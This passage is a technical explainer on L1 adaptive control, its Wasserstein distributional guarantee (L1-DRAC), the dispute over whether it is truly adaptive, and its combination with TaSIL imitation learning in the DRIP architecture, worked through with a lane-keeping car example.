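$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + \Lambda$$

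In the general form, $f$ describes the nominal system with the policy already in charge, and $g$ describes how the correction acts on the state. Three equations define the controller:

$$\text{predictor:}\quad \frac{d\hat x}{dt} = f(t,x)+g(t)\,u+\hat\Lambda-\lambda_s(\hat x-x)$$

$$\text{adaptation law:}\quad \hat\Lambda = -\frac{\lambda_s}{e^{\lambda_s T_s}-1}\,(\hat x-x)\quad\text{at the latest sample}$$

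$$\text{low-pass filter:}\quad \frac{du}{dt} = -\omega\,(u+\hat\Lambda^{\parallel})$$

The predictor computes where the car should be, $\hat x$, from the nominal model and the current estimate $\hat\Lambda$ of the unknown term. The constant $\lambda_s$ pulls the prediction back toward the measured state. Once per sampling period $T_s$, the adaptation law converts the prediction error into a new estimate. The filter then turns the part of the estimate that the controls can counteract, $\hat\Lambda^\parallel$, into a smooth correction. Its bandwidth $\omega$ sets how quickly the correction follows the estimate.

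In an example with $\lambda_s=1$ per second and $T_s=10$ ms, a wind starts pushing the car at 0.3 m/s. The estimate is zero for the first 10 ms, so the car drifts 3 mm from its predicted position. The adaptation law multiplies this error by 99.5 to get an estimate of 0.297 m/s, which is 99% of the true push. With $\omega=5$ radians per second, the correction reaches 63% of the estimate after 0.2 seconds and 95% after 0.6 seconds. With the correction, the car settles 3 mm off center in the steady wind instead of 30 cm.

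The factor of 99.5 removes the existing prediction error by the end of the next period. Any error in the next sample therefore comes only from the latest push, and the controller needs no assumption about the push's form.

Random gusts make the individual estimates very noisy. If gusts move the car by about 1 cm in 10 ms, the adaptation law estimates a push of about 1 m/s, three times the steady wind. The estimate mixes model error with randomness, and Gahlawat and colleagues point out that a controller can't in general separate the two. The filter averages over many samples, so the steering responds to the persistent part of the estimate more than to each jolt. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, an early paper on the older L1 method, says the filter's purpose is to keep the control signal at low frequencies however fast the adaptation runs.

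### What the filter leaves uncancelled

With perfect estimates, the filter alone would determine how much of a disturbance still reaches the car. For a push that varies sinusoidally at $\Omega$ radians per second, the remaining share is

$$\frac{\Omega}{\sqrt{\Omega^2+\omega^2}}$$

When a push repeats every 1.8 seconds (3.5 rad/s), 57% of its size remains after correction at a filter bandwidth of 5, and 7% remains at a bandwidth of 50. At the lower bandwidth, the filter passes 82% of the push's size, but more than 18% remains because the correction lags the push by about a tenth of a cycle. Slower disturbances are easier to cancel. At 0.5 rad/s, 10% remains at a bandwidth of 5 and 1% at 50.

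L1 adaptive control is named after the L1 norm, which bounds the effect of any push, sinusoidal or not. A system's L1 norm is the area under the absolute value of its response to a brief impulse. It equals the largest output that any input of size at most 1 can produce. The method's proofs use this norm to determine the filter's bandwidth, according to *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, by the University of Illinois group that developed the method. For the lane car without a correction, the norm is 1, so a push of up to 0.3 m/s can move the car at most 0.3 m. With perfect estimates and a bandwidth of 5, the norm falls to 0.27 and the largest offset to 8 cm. A wind that reverses direction at the worst moment would cause that offset, while one that starts suddenly and stays constant would cause half of it.

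### Why the bandwidth cannot simply be raised

A higher bandwidth makes the car less tolerant of delay. Cameras, computers and steering motors all take time, so each correction responds to where the car was a moment ago. If the correction is strong and late, it pushes the car past the center, the next one pushes it back harder, and the oscillation grows. For the lane car with perfect estimates, this happens once the total delay reaches $\pi/(2\omega)$ seconds:

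| Bandwidth (rad/s) | Share of a 3.5 rad/s push that remains | Largest offset from any push up to 0.3 m/s | Delay at which the car becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 30 cm | none |
| 5 | 57% | 8.0 cm | 0.31 s |
| 20 | 17% | 2.6 cm | 0.08 s |
| 50 | 7% | 1.1 cm | 0.03 s |

If the car's total delay is 0.1 seconds, the bandwidth has to stay below about 16, and even at 16 more than a fifth of the 3.5 rad/s push remains. Engineers would stay well below that limit because delays vary. *A fuzzy logic feedback filter design tuned with PSO* (2018) describes the same trade-off, in which raising the bandwidth reduces the robustness margin and regaining that margin requires a slower desired response.

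Noise also limits the bandwidth. The random part of the correction grows with the square root of $\omega$, so raising $\omega$ from 5 to 50 roughly triples the jitter in the steering command. This jitter wears out the steering motor, and a motor with limited speed cannot follow the command.

Faster estimation does not have the same drawback. The Illinois group's central claim for L1 control is that adaptation can be arbitrarily fast while the tolerated delay stays above a fixed positive value. The lane car, for example, tolerates a delay of 0.31 seconds at a bandwidth of 5 even if the estimate is instantaneous. *Adaptive and Efficient Model Predictive Control for Booster Reentry* (2021) follows the usual practice of adapting as fast as the processor allows and choosing the filter's cutoff by weighing performance against robustness.

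### The distributional theorem

Write $\mathbb X_t$ for the distribution of the true state at time $t$ and $\mathbb X^\star_t$ for the nominal one. Under the assumptions set out below, with a suitable bandwidth and sampling period, Gahlawat and colleagues prove that

$$W_{2p}(\mathbb X_t,\mathbb X^\star_t) < \rho(p)\qquad\text{for all } t\in[0,T]$$

The number $p$ can be any whole number up to a limit $p^\star$, and $p=1$ gives the order-2 Wasserstein distance. The radius $\rho(p)$ does not depend on the length of the drive, $T$, because contraction keeps old deviations from accumulating.

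The effect of the initial mismatch also fades. If the true car's starting distribution is 0.5 m from the nominal one and the nominal car contracts at a rate of 1 per second, then after two seconds the mismatch adds as much to the bound as a 7 cm mismatch would at the start. The paper therefore gives a second, smaller radius that holds from any chosen time onward.

L1-DRAC needs no samples from the true distribution. The usual way to build a Wasserstein ball that contains an unknown distribution is to draw many samples from it and choose a radius that shrinks as the sample grows. Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering*, explain that this doesn't work for a moving machine because the distribution changes from moment to moment and the controller observes only one state at each. L1-DRAC instead keeps the true distribution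 inside a ball whose size the designer has already calculated from limits on the unknown terms, though an engineer may well need data to establish those limits.

Higher values of $p$ give information about rare events. If the analysis starts from the average distance between actual starting states, the theorem also implies

$$\Pr\big(\lVert X_t-X^\star_t\rVert\ge e\,\rho(p)\big) < e^{-2p}$$

where $e\approx2.72$. For $p=1$ the probability of a deviation larger than $2.72\,\rho(1)$ is below 13.5%. For $p=3$ the limit on the probability is 0.25%, but $\rho(3)$ is larger than $\rho(1)$. Gahlawat and colleagues show that the radius grows at most like $p^2$, so the deviation bound for a failure probability $\delta$ grows like $\log^2\sqrt{1/\delta}$. With only the first two moments it would grow like $\sqrt{1/\delta}$. At one failure in a million these expressions are about 48 and 1,000, although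 the constants in front of them differ. Like the bound on the expected distance, this one covers each moment separately.

### How the radius comes about

The proof introduces an ideal controller that no one could build, because it has exact values for the unknown terms and the random gusts. Its correction still has to pass through the filter. Gahlawat and colleagues call the resulting motion the reference process and regard it as the best achievable performance. The distance from the nominal system to the reference process is bounded by $\rho_r$, and the distance from the reference process to the true system, whose controller has only sampled estimates, is bounded by $\rho_a$. The triangle inequality then gives the full radius, $\rho=\rho_r+\rho_a$.

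The designer chooses the numbers in a fixed order:

1. Pick $\rho_r$ and $\rho_a$ large enough to satisfy two inequalities. With some constants merged, the one for $\rho_r$ is

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta^\perp}{\lambda}\Big)\rho_r^2\ \ge\ W_0^2+\Gamma(\rho_r,\omega)+\epsilon$$

2. Raise the bandwidth until the error due to the filter fits into the remaining margin.
3. Shorten the sampling period until the estimation error fits into what is left after that.

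Here $\lambda$ is the contraction rate of the nominal system, $W_0$ is the distance between the starting distributions, and $\epsilon$ is a margin the designer picks. The constant $\Delta^\perp$ limits how fast disturbances outside the control channels can grow, and $\Gamma$ collects the effects of noise. A large enough $\rho_r$ always exists, because $\Gamma$ grows no faster than $\rho_r^{3/2}$ while the left side grows like $\rho_r^2$.

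Below a certain filter bandwidth, no radius $\rho_r$ satisfies the conditions, because part of the filter's error term grows like $\rho_r^2$.

Noise makes increasing the filter's bandwidth less effective at reducing error. In *Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2020), a predecessor that combines contraction with L1 control for systems without noise, the filter's error term shrinks in proportion to $1/\omega$. In the covariance-steering paper, Gahlawat and colleagues state that it shrinks like $1/\sqrt\omega$ and that the estimation term shrinks like $\sqrt{T_s}$. To reduce the filter's term tenfold, a designer needs ten times the bandwidth without noise and a hundred times with it. The lane car's tolerance for delay would fall by the same factor in each case.

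Part of the radius remains even with unlimited bandwidth, because the proof bounds the Wasserstein distance by the typical gap between a nominal car and a true car that meet independent gusts. Suppose the known noise makes the nominal car wander around its average path with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The gap between two independent cars is then typically at least 10 cm, so the theorem's radius is at least 10 cm too, even if the two distributions are identical and the actual distance between them is zero. That would be a substantial part of the safety margin in a lane with 85 cm to spare on each side.

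### What has to be true of the car

Each assumption limits the machines to which the theorem applies.

The nominal system under its policy must contract at a known rate $\lambda$ in every state, including states far from any recording. A human driver may well meet this condition near the lane center, but several meters away the driver might change lanes or stop.

The unknown drift $\Lambda_\mu$ may grow at most in proportion to the size of the state, and the unknown noise $\Lambda_\sigma$ at most in proportion to the square root of that size. Both limits must be known, but neither term has to be bounded, whereas some earlier guarantees for systems driven by Brownian motion require bounded noise strength. The stricter limit on noise keeps $\Gamma$ below $\rho_r^2$. If the noise could grow in proportion to the state, both sides of the inequality might grow equally fast, and no radius would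 be guaranteed to exist.

The unknown drift must be smooth, meaning that it does not change abruptly with time or state. A patch of ice, where grip drops within a few centimeters, would require a very large smoothness constant.

*Limited disturbances outside the control channels.* Control engineers call a disturbance matched if it acts where the controls act, and unmatched otherwise. In the simplified car, the controller moves the car sideways directly, so every push is matched. In a real car, steering changes the heading, which then changes the offset, so steering can immediately counter an unexpected turning force but not a wind that shifts the whole car sideways. The controller discards the unmatched part of its estimate and relies on contraction to limit the effect of unmatched disturbances.

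This requires $\lambda$ to exceed the growth constants of the unmatched drift. The radius $\rho_r$ increases sharply as those constants approach $\lambda$. If $\Delta^\perp$ is half of $\lambda$, the factor multiplying $\rho_r^2$ is 0.5, and $\rho_r$ is at least 1.4 times as large as it would be without unmatched drift. At 90% of $\lambda$, it is at least 3.2 times as large.

The guarantee assumes that $g$, the function that determines the effect of the controls, may change with time but not with the state. A given steering angle turns a car faster at 30 m/s than at 10 m/s, so this assumption fails if speed is part of the state. An engineer could treat speed as a schedule fixed in advance, but the guarantee would then apply only to cars that keep to the schedule.

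The model also leaves out sensor noise, delays before commands take effect, and limits on the size of commands, all of which matter on the road. A 1 cm error in the measured offset would change a 10 ms estimate by about 1 m/s. Because of these omissions, a designer can always satisfy the theorem's conditions by raising the bandwidth and shortening the sampling period. The upper limit on bandwidth comes from a separate robustness analysis, and the theorem does not guarantee that the required bandwidth stays below that limit.

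### A radius without a number

The L1-DRAC paper presents the system, the design rules and the proofs, but has no section devoted to an experiment or a worked example. It gives the radius $\rho$ as a formula, without a value for a car, an aircraft or any other real machine. The covariance-steering paper simplifies the setting to a linear nominal system with only matched uncertainty. In that setting, the radius is the sum of the scaled starting mismatch, a constant for the known noise, and tolerances chosen by the designer. This paper also leaves $\rho$ as a symbol, which a planner uses as a safety margin.

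Calculating the radius would take considerable work. The L1-DRAC paper assumes known values for more than thirty constants, such as growth and smoothness limits for the matched and unmatched parts of both the drift and the noise. Every overestimate enlarges the radius, and an underestimate invalidates the certificate without the calculation showing that anything is wrong.

The available test of the distributional controller is a simulation presented in a NASA seminar, *A Distributionally Robust Adaptive Approach to Data-driven Control* (Gahlawat and Karumanchi, 2023). The simulation applied the controller to the rotation rates of a quadrotor with unknown drift and noise. The true and nominal distributions diverged without the controller. With it, the Wasserstein distance between them stayed bounded and settled at a nonzero value, which the presenters attribute to the independent noise in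 the two systems. The test supports the controller, but it doesn't show how tight the bound is, because the slides state no certified radius for comparison. Rotation rates are also a favorable case, since a quadrotor's motors can produce torque about all three axes, so every disturbance is matched.

### Flights with the older controller

L1 adaptive control without the distributional theorem has a much longer record. Cao and Hovakimyan introduced it in 2006, and by 2011 Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, were presenting it as a method for aircraft and other systems whose failure endangers people. The L1-DRAC paper lists three kinds of flying machine that have used it:

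- AirSTAR, NASA's 5.5% scale model of a generic transport aircraft
- a Learjet operated by the research company Calspan
- several uncrewed aerial vehicles

Gahlawat and Karumanchi also mention tests on an F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base and uses in oil drilling and hydraulic pumps. They name companies that have commercialized the method, including Raymarine, which sells boat autopilots, and the machinery maker Caterpillar.

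These tests show that the predictor, estimator and filter can run on real hardware with real delays, and that pilots and engineers trusted the combination enough to fly it. They don't test the Wasserstein bound. The theory at the time of the flights covered individual trajectories under bounded disturbances, and the distributional version came later. To check that bound, a team would have to repeat the same maneuver many times, estimate the spread of states at each moment and compare it with the nominal spread. Flying an aircraft also differs from steering a car by camera, because an aircraft's instruments measure rotation and airspeed directly.

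### The dispute over whether L1 control is adaptive

In 2014 several prominent control theorists, including Ioannou and Annaswamy, strongly criticized the older method in *L1-Adaptive Control*. They treated it as standard model reference adaptive control with an added filter. The standard method adjusts a controller's parameters until the machine behaves like a chosen model. They analyzed a simple system whose state is fully measured and concluded that the filter worsens both performance and robust stability.

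Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the method amounts to a much older one. The lane car shows how their argument works. The filter equation is $du/dt=-\omega(u+\hat\Lambda)$, and the car's own motion gives $u+\Lambda=dx/dt+x$. If the estimate equals the true push plus an error $\eta$, substituting and integrating gives

$$u = -\omega x-\omega\int x\,dt-\omega\int \eta\,dt$$

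up to a constant set by the starting conditions. The first two terms form a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to the current offset and to its sum over time. Engineers have used PI controllers for about a century. Its gains depend only on $\omega$ and the nominal model, not on the unknown push.

For a class of linear systems, Ortega and Panteley prove that the effect of the estimation error goes to zero whenever the state stays bounded. They also prove that if the PI controller can't stabilize the system, the L1 controller can't either. In their view, this explains the L1 controller's successful applications, because PI controllers are robust and reject constant disturbances.

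Ortega and Panteley also object to the condition used to choose the bandwidth. If a badly loaded car drifts from the center at an extra 3 m/s for each meter of offset, the PI controller stabilizes it at any bandwidth above 2, but the L1 norm condition requires about 3.7. They point to a tension, since an unstable system needs a high bandwidth but, according to the method's own literature, robustness limits the bandwidth.

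Hovakimyan's group responded on its University of Illinois website that the theoretical claims were "plainly wrong" and that the papers would mislead readers, and linked to detailed rebuttals. Some of the group's own work, however, is close to the critics' description. Ortega and Panteley quote an earlier abstract by Hovakimyan and coauthors saying that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". In *Filter Design for L1 Adaptive Output–Feedback Controller*, Kim, Kharisov and Hovakimyan show that one version's ideal form is equivalent to a disturbance observer, an established design that estimates an unknown push and subtracts it. *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014), which Hovakimyan co-wrote, considers controllers that adapt only to disturbances at the input. The closed loop is then linear, and the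 paper concedes that "adaptive" may be the wrong word.

L1-DRAC fits that description fairly well. Its adaptation law multiplies the prediction error by a fixed number and never learns a parameter, so the controller is linear when the nominal model is linear. This doesn't weaken the theorem, which concerns the behavior of the complete system, whatever the controller is called. With random gusts, the estimation error does not decay to zero, so Ortega and Panteley's convergence result doesn't apply directly.

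They also call the older performance bounds fragile because these require the predictor to start in exactly the machine's state. This criticism does partly apply to L1-DRAC, whose analysis makes the same assumption, though Gahlawat and colleagues describe it as a simplification that isn't strictly necessary.

Because of this dispute, engineers need a comparison of L1-DRAC with a PI controller or a disturbance observer of the same bandwidth. The quadrotor simulation only compares the system with and without L1-DRAC, so it can't show whether the simpler controllers would have kept the distributions just as close.

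## Combining the two bounds in a layered architecture

TaSIL limits how far a learned policy strays from the expert on the nominal system, and L1-DRAC, an adaptive controller, limits how far the true system strays from the nominal one. Gahlawat and colleagues combine them in the Distributionally Robust Imitation Policy (DRIP), presented at the AIAA SciTech Forum, an aerospace conference, in January 2026. DRIP's certificate is the sum of the two limits. The sum is valid only if the learned policy has the properties that the L1-DRAC theorem assumes, and the proof has gaps on this point.

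### Slow planning above fast tracking

Layered control divides a task among controllers that run at different speeds. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, illustrate it with the Apollo design. Guidance chose a path, navigation estimated the craft's position and motion from its sensors, and control kept the craft on the path. Their general scheme puts slow decisions about goals at the top, trajectory planning in the middle and fast feedback at the bottom. In a car, the top layer might choose a route every few minutes, while the bottom layer adjusts the steering a hundred times a second.

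The layers come from one large optimization problem, whose solution is a control law that completes the task without ever violating a limit. Solving this problem directly is usually impractical, so the designer gives the planner its own copy $r$ of the state $x$, then drops the requirement that $r=x$. The planner can now choose $r$ with a simplified model, and the feedback controller keeps $x$ close to $r$. The planner must allow for the tracking error, which is the difference between $x$ and $r$. If the controller can guarantee a bound on this error, the planner tightens every limit by that bound.

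Matni and colleagues give the example of a small robot in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The robot has to visit the center and then reach a corner region where both coordinates are at least 0.9. They assume a tracking error of at most 0.05 in each coordinate, so the planner has to keep both planned coordinates between −0.95 and 0.95 to ensure the robot stays in the square. To ensure it reaches the corner region, the planner also has to aim for at least 0.95 in each coordinate. Only the point (0.95, 0.95) satisfies both conditions. With an error bound of 0.06, no plan could be guaranteed to work, even if the bound were correct.

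Matni and colleagues leave model errors and random disturbances out of this derivation and say that handling them systematically is an important open problem. They suggest assume-guarantee contracts, in which each layer's designer states what the layer guarantees and under which assumptions. Matni and Ames also coauthored DRIP, which applies this idea to a learned policy.

### The contract between policy and controller

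DRIP places the learned policy in the middle layer and L1-DRAC in the bottom layer. In the lane example, the policy might choose a steering command ten times a second, and the adaptive controller would add a correction to it a hundred times a second. The policy passes commands down to the controller, as in most layered designs. A planner above them can use the controller's certified radius as a safety margin, as in the covariance-steering paper by Gahlawat and colleagues.

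In *Ontological robustness for certification of autonomous systems*, Hovakimyan argues that such an exchange has been difficult because engineers measure robustness differently at each layer. Planners often work with probability distributions, while low-level controller designers use gain and delay margins. A Wasserstein radius describes the controller's performance in a form that a stochastic planner can use directly.

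| Layer | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy (TaSIL) | On the nominal system, the path stays close to the expert's | The nominal system contracts under the expert, and the expert's derivatives are available |
| Adaptive controller (L1-DRAC) | The distribution of the true state stays within a known radius of the nominal one | The nominal system contracts under the learned policy, its states have bounded moments, and the unknown terms stay within known limits |

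The controller needs no training, so engineers can add it to a TaSIL policy without retraining the policy. If the car later carries a heavier load, they can recalculate the controller's radius and keep the policy. However, the radius also depends on how large the states become under the learned policy, so the controller and policy are not completely separate. TaSIL does not guarantee a limit on the size of the states or contraction under the learned policy.

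### Splitting the total imitation gap

The proof compares three runs:

- $x^\star_t$, the nominal car under the human's policy
- $x'_t$, the nominal car under the learned policy
- $X_t$, the true car under the learned policy plus the adaptive controller

In these terms, the total imitation gap is

$$\Upsilon=\max_{t\in[0,T]}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_t-x^\star_t\rVert$$

Gahlawat and colleagues insert the run $x'_t$ between the other two. By the triangle inequality,

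$$\Upsilon\ \le\ \max_t\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x'_t-x^\star_t\rVert\ +\ \max_t\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_t-x'_t\rVert$$

The first term is the policy's error on a perfectly modeled car. The second is the effect of model error, random disturbance and different starting conditions. Suppose at some moment the human's run on the model is at the lane center, the network's run on the model is 12 cm to the left, and wind has pushed the real car back to 4 cm left of center. The real car is 4 cm from the human's run, but the two terms add up to $12+8=20$ cm. The sum never underestimates the distance, but it overestimates it when the errors partly cancel.

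To bound the policy term, Gahlawat and colleagues first show that contraction under the expert implies incremental input-to-state stability, the property TaSIL needs. If the nominal car contracts at rate $\lambda$ and $\Delta_g$ limits the strength of the controls, the best choice of a free constant in their proof gives

$$\text{largest deviation}\ \le\ \frac{\Delta_g}{\lambda}\times\text{largest policy error}$$

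where the policy error refers to the states the learned policy reaches. In the lane example, $\lambda$ is 1 per second and $\Delta_g$ is 1. A bias of 0.02 m per step at ten steps a second is 0.2 m/s, so the deviation is at most 0.2 m, as in the earlier calculation. The gain is linear, which means that matching first derivatives is enough. TaSIL's theorem then provides a bound $\rho_{\text{TaSIL}}$.

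For the uncertainty term, they apply the L1-DRAC theorem with the learned policy's run on the model as the nominal process, which gives $\rho_{L_1}$. The total is

$$\Upsilon\ \le\ \rho_{\text{TaSIL}}+\rho_{L_1}$$

TaSIL's bound covers the whole run at once, but L1-DRAC's covers each moment separately, and so the sum does too.

### A floor that more demonstrations cannot remove

The learning term shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$ as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. The control term does not shrink, because the adaptive controller learns nothing from the demonstrations. If the learning term is 0.60 m with 20 demonstrations and the control term is 0.30 m, the rate gives:

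| Demonstrations | Learning term | Control term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 m | 0.30 m | 0.90 m |
| 100 | 0.18 m | 0.30 m | 0.48 m |
| 1,000 | 0.03 m | 0.30 m | 0.33 m |
| 10,000 | 0.004 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |

The first 80 extra demonstrations bring the total bound within the car's 0.85 m of spare lane. After the first thousand, more demonstrations barely lower the bound, and only a faster controller, a better model or a calmer environment can reduce it much further.

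Part of this floor is physical, since the true car wanders randomly. DRIP's nominal system has no random term, so all of that wandering counts toward the gap. If gusts move the lane car by about 1 cm in 10 ms, it wanders around its average path with a standard deviation of about 7 cm. An adaptive controller with perfect estimates and a bandwidth of 5 radians per second would reduce this to about 3 cm. A higher bandwidth would reduce it further, within the limits set by delay.

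The two terms also respond very differently to the required confidence. The learning term grows like $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, and the control term grows at most like $\log^2\sqrt{1/\delta}$. Relative to their values at 10%, these rates are:

| Failure probability | Learning term | Control term |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 |
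| One in a million | 100,000 | 36 |

Gahlawat and colleagues conclude that the combined system needs as many demonstrations as TaSIL alone. At a fixed number of demonstrations, the learning term dominates when the allowed failure probability is very small. At a fixed failure probability, the control term dominates once there are enough demonstrations. A bound on a single run requires both parts to hold at once. If each part may fail with a probability of 1%, the combined bound may fail with a probability of up to 2%.

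### The simulated test

Gahlawat and colleagues tested DRIP on an artificial system with four state variables. The known dynamics contain a neural network $h$, and the expert cancels $h$ and adds a stabilizing feedback $K$. Training used 20 expert trajectories. In the true system, each coordinate also has an unknown drift of $0.1+0.05\lVert X\rVert$ and random noise of strength $0.1+0.05\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert}$.

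These disturbances are severe enough that the state diverges unless $K$ adds enough damping. When all four coordinates grow together, the drift pushes the state outward at 0.1 per unit of distance from the origin, and the system's built-in damping is only 0.05. Gahlawat and colleagues do not report the value of $K$.

They compared three conditions over 100 trajectories:

| Condition | Reported outcome |
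|---|---|
| TaSIL on the nominal system | Behaved as the theory predicts |
| TaSIL alone on the uncertain system | Became unstable |
| TaSIL with L1-DRAC on the uncertain system | Remained stable, with a bounded imitation gap |

The results appear as a plot of the total imitation gap. The difference between the last two conditions is good evidence that a learned policy can need a second controller even when it copies the expert well. But the system is a favorable case, because it has four independent controls for its four states and so every disturbance is matched.

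The test also leaves out some informative comparisons. It has no run that combines plain behavior cloning with L1-DRAC, so the results can't show how much TaSIL contributed. There is also no run with a proportional-integral controller in place of L1-DRAC.

Gahlawat and colleagues give no value for the theoretical bound, $\rho_{\text{TaSIL}} + \rho_{L_1}$, or for either of its terms, so the plot shows that the gap is bounded but not whether the certificate would have been close to it. The learning term probably would not have been close. The bound that Pfrommer and colleagues prove for the expected training loss on new starts contains a universal constant known only to be below one million. Even if this constant were 1, the bound for a policy with 1,000 parameters and 20 demonstrations would be about 150, on a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

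### Contraction under the learned policy

The proof assumes that the nominal system contracts under the expert's policy, but L1-DRAC needs it to contract under the learned policy because that policy runs on the car. Gahlawat and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They propose designing the adaptive controller to treat the difference between the policies as an extra disturbance that grows at most linearly with the state, but they do not work out this step.

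Whether it can work depends on the slopes of the two policies. If they differ by at most $\kappa$ in every state, the nominal system under the learned policy contracts at a rate of at least

$$\lambda-\Delta_g\,\kappa$$

The human in the lane example corrects at 1 m/s per meter of offset, so $\lambda=1$. A learned policy whose slope differs from the human's by 0.25 still contracts at a rate of 0.75 per second. The earlier policy with slope +0.1 per step (+1 per second) differs by 2, and its errors grow at a rate of 1 per second.

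The paper's smoothness assumption allows such a policy because it limits the size of the slope but not its sign. Any limit that allows the human's slope of −1 also allows +1.

TaSIL training helps near the recorded paths. Suppose the two policies' slopes there agree to within 0.25 per second, and each slope changes by at most 1 per second for each meter of offset. The learned policy is then certain to be contracting within about 0.37 m of a recorded path. But L1-DRAC's theorem requires contraction everywhere, and random disturbances with no upper limit will sometimes push the car out of any such region.

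Treating the difference as a disturbance doesn't easily solve this. The adaptive controller reacts to errors in its prediction of the car's motion. If the prediction uses the learned policy's command, which the car is carrying out, the policy's mistakes cause no prediction error and the controller doesn't correct them. To correct them, the controller would need the expert's command in every state, which the policy was supposed to replace.

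Checking the learned policy itself would be more direct. Engineers know the nominal model and the trained network, so they can calculate the slope of the combined system in any state. For a system with four state variables, a check over a bounded region may be practical, but L1-DRAC's theorem would still need a version that holds only within that region. The check would be much harder for a policy that steers from camera images.

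### Training starts and new starts

L1-DRAC also requires a known bound on a high moment of the state's size under the learned policy. The proof uses the sixth moment for a failure probability of 1% and the fourteenth for one in a million. High moments give great weight to rare bad runs. For example, if the learned policy takes the car 100 m off course in 1% of runs and keeps it exactly on course in the rest, the square root of the second moment of the deviation is 10 m, but the fourteenth root of the fourteenth moment is 72 m.

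TaSIL provides no such limit for new starting states, so Gahlawat and colleagues restrict the final bound to the $n$ starting states in the demonstrations. The true car may still start from any distribution, but the certificate compares it only with the expert's runs from those recorded states.

This changes the meaning of both terms. The $\log n/n$ rate describes how TaSIL performs on new starts, which the final bound no longer covers. Engineers don't need such a theorem for the recorded starts because they can measure the training loss directly. If the policy exactly matched the expert's actions and derivatives on those starts, the learning term would be zero even with a single demonstration, though the policy might do badly on other starts.

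The control term now includes the distance between recorded and actual starts. In the L1-DRAC paper, Gahlawat and colleagues show that the radius always exceeds the distance between the starting distributions. A new start rarely coincides with a recorded one, so some distance remains even if both come from the same distribution. In four dimensions, halving this distance takes roughly 16 times as many recorded starts. The control term therefore depends slightly on the data, although more data can't reduce it below a certain level.

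The definition of the gap also allows any pairing between the two sets of starts. If the offsets in both sets have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, random pairing gives a typical distance of 0.42 m between paired starts, but pairing each start with a similar one can bring that distance close to zero.

### From a probability to an expectation

TaSIL's theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap on one newly drawn start stays below $\rho_{\text{TaSIL}}$. DRIP uses the same number as a bound on the expected gap. This doesn't follow, because the theorem doesn't limit the gap in the remaining cases. For example, if 1% of runs end 10 m from the expert's path, they add 0.1 m to the expected gap, but they add 10 m if they end 1 km away.

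Gahlawat and colleagues justify the step by noting that a bound on the whole run implies a bound at each moment. That is correct, but it doesn't turn a high-probability statement into an expectation. Doing so also requires a limit on the gap in runs where the learning guarantee fails, or some other control over how much those runs contribute to the average.

With such a limit, an earlier step in TaSIL's proof gives a better result than the theorem DRIP cites. Pfrommer and colleagues bound the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$ on the expert's paths before turning to single runs. Suppose the gap is at most $C\ell$ whenever the loss on a run is at most $\ell_0$, and at most $B$ otherwise. By Markov's inequality, the loss exceeds $\ell_0$ in at most a fraction $\mathbb{E}[\ell]/\ell_0$ of runs, so

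$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\ \le\ \Big(C+\frac{B}{\ell_0}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]$$

The expected loss falls like $\log n/n$ and depends only logarithmically on the probability of an unlucky set of demonstrations. The expected gap would then scale the same way, without the factor $1/\delta$ that becomes large at high confidence. A safety case may still need a bound on the gap in individual runs, and that bound keeps the original dependence on $\delta$.

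A useful $B$ is hard to find. Smooth policies guarantee a finite value over a finite drive, but in the lane example an error that grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per second from a bias of 0.2 m/s would reach about $10^{25}$ m after a minute. A roadside barrier, or a supervisor that stops the car, would give a realistic limit, but the proof would have to include it. A limit that held for every start would also keep all moments of the state bounded, so unbounded moments would no longer be a reason to restrict the certificate to the recorded starts.

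In their July 2026 follow-up, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan state that TaSIL's guarantee holds with high probability for new initial states, as in the original theorem. For the adaptive controller, they assume that a radius exists for the learned policy, so whether the system contracts under that policy remains open.

### A model that fits its demonstrations

DRIP's demonstrations come from the true system, with its unknown terms and random disturbances. Engineers use these demonstrations to fit the nominal model and a nominal expert policy. Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the model reproduces every demonstrated trajectory. Elsewhere the model may be wrong, and L1-DRAC is supposed to handle the error.

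Even the first assumption is hard to meet when disturbances are random. Two recordings from the same start will differ, but a deterministic model with a deterministic policy produces only one path from each start. In the gusty lane example, a model of the average motion would typically miss the recorded positions by about 7 cm. A model flexible enough to follow each recording exactly would treat past gusts as part of the car's dynamics. Gahlawat and colleagues note that the remaining error can be added to the bound. The added term must measure the distance between whole trajectories, because small one-step prediction errors can accumulate.

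Fitting an expert policy also lets engineers differentiate the fitted policy, even if the original expert was a human, and check whether the fitted model contracts under it. But the certificate then applies to the fitted expert, and if that policy has the wrong slope, TaSIL will copy it.

The simulation doesn't test this part of the argument. Its 20 demonstrations came from the nominal system, with a known model and expert, so the model fitted them exactly from the start.

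## Using the certified set for training and planning

DRIP trains its policy without using the adaptive controller's radius $\rho$, so the policy does not account for deviations that the controller leaves uncorrected. Gahlawat and colleagues name two-way communication between the layers as the next step, so that the policy or planner above the controller would also use $\rho$. One paper has since used the radius to train a policy, and two others use it to plan a path. In these papers' experiments, however, the researchers chose or adjusted the radius by hand.

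### Training in a ball around the expert's path

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan build the radius into TaSIL's loss. They place a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho_L=\rho+\rho_a$ around each recorded state. The controller's $\rho$ covers the distance from the true system to a nominal system that includes the known noise. The extra term $\rho_a$ covers the distance from that system to the noise-free path of the demonstrations. The new loss is

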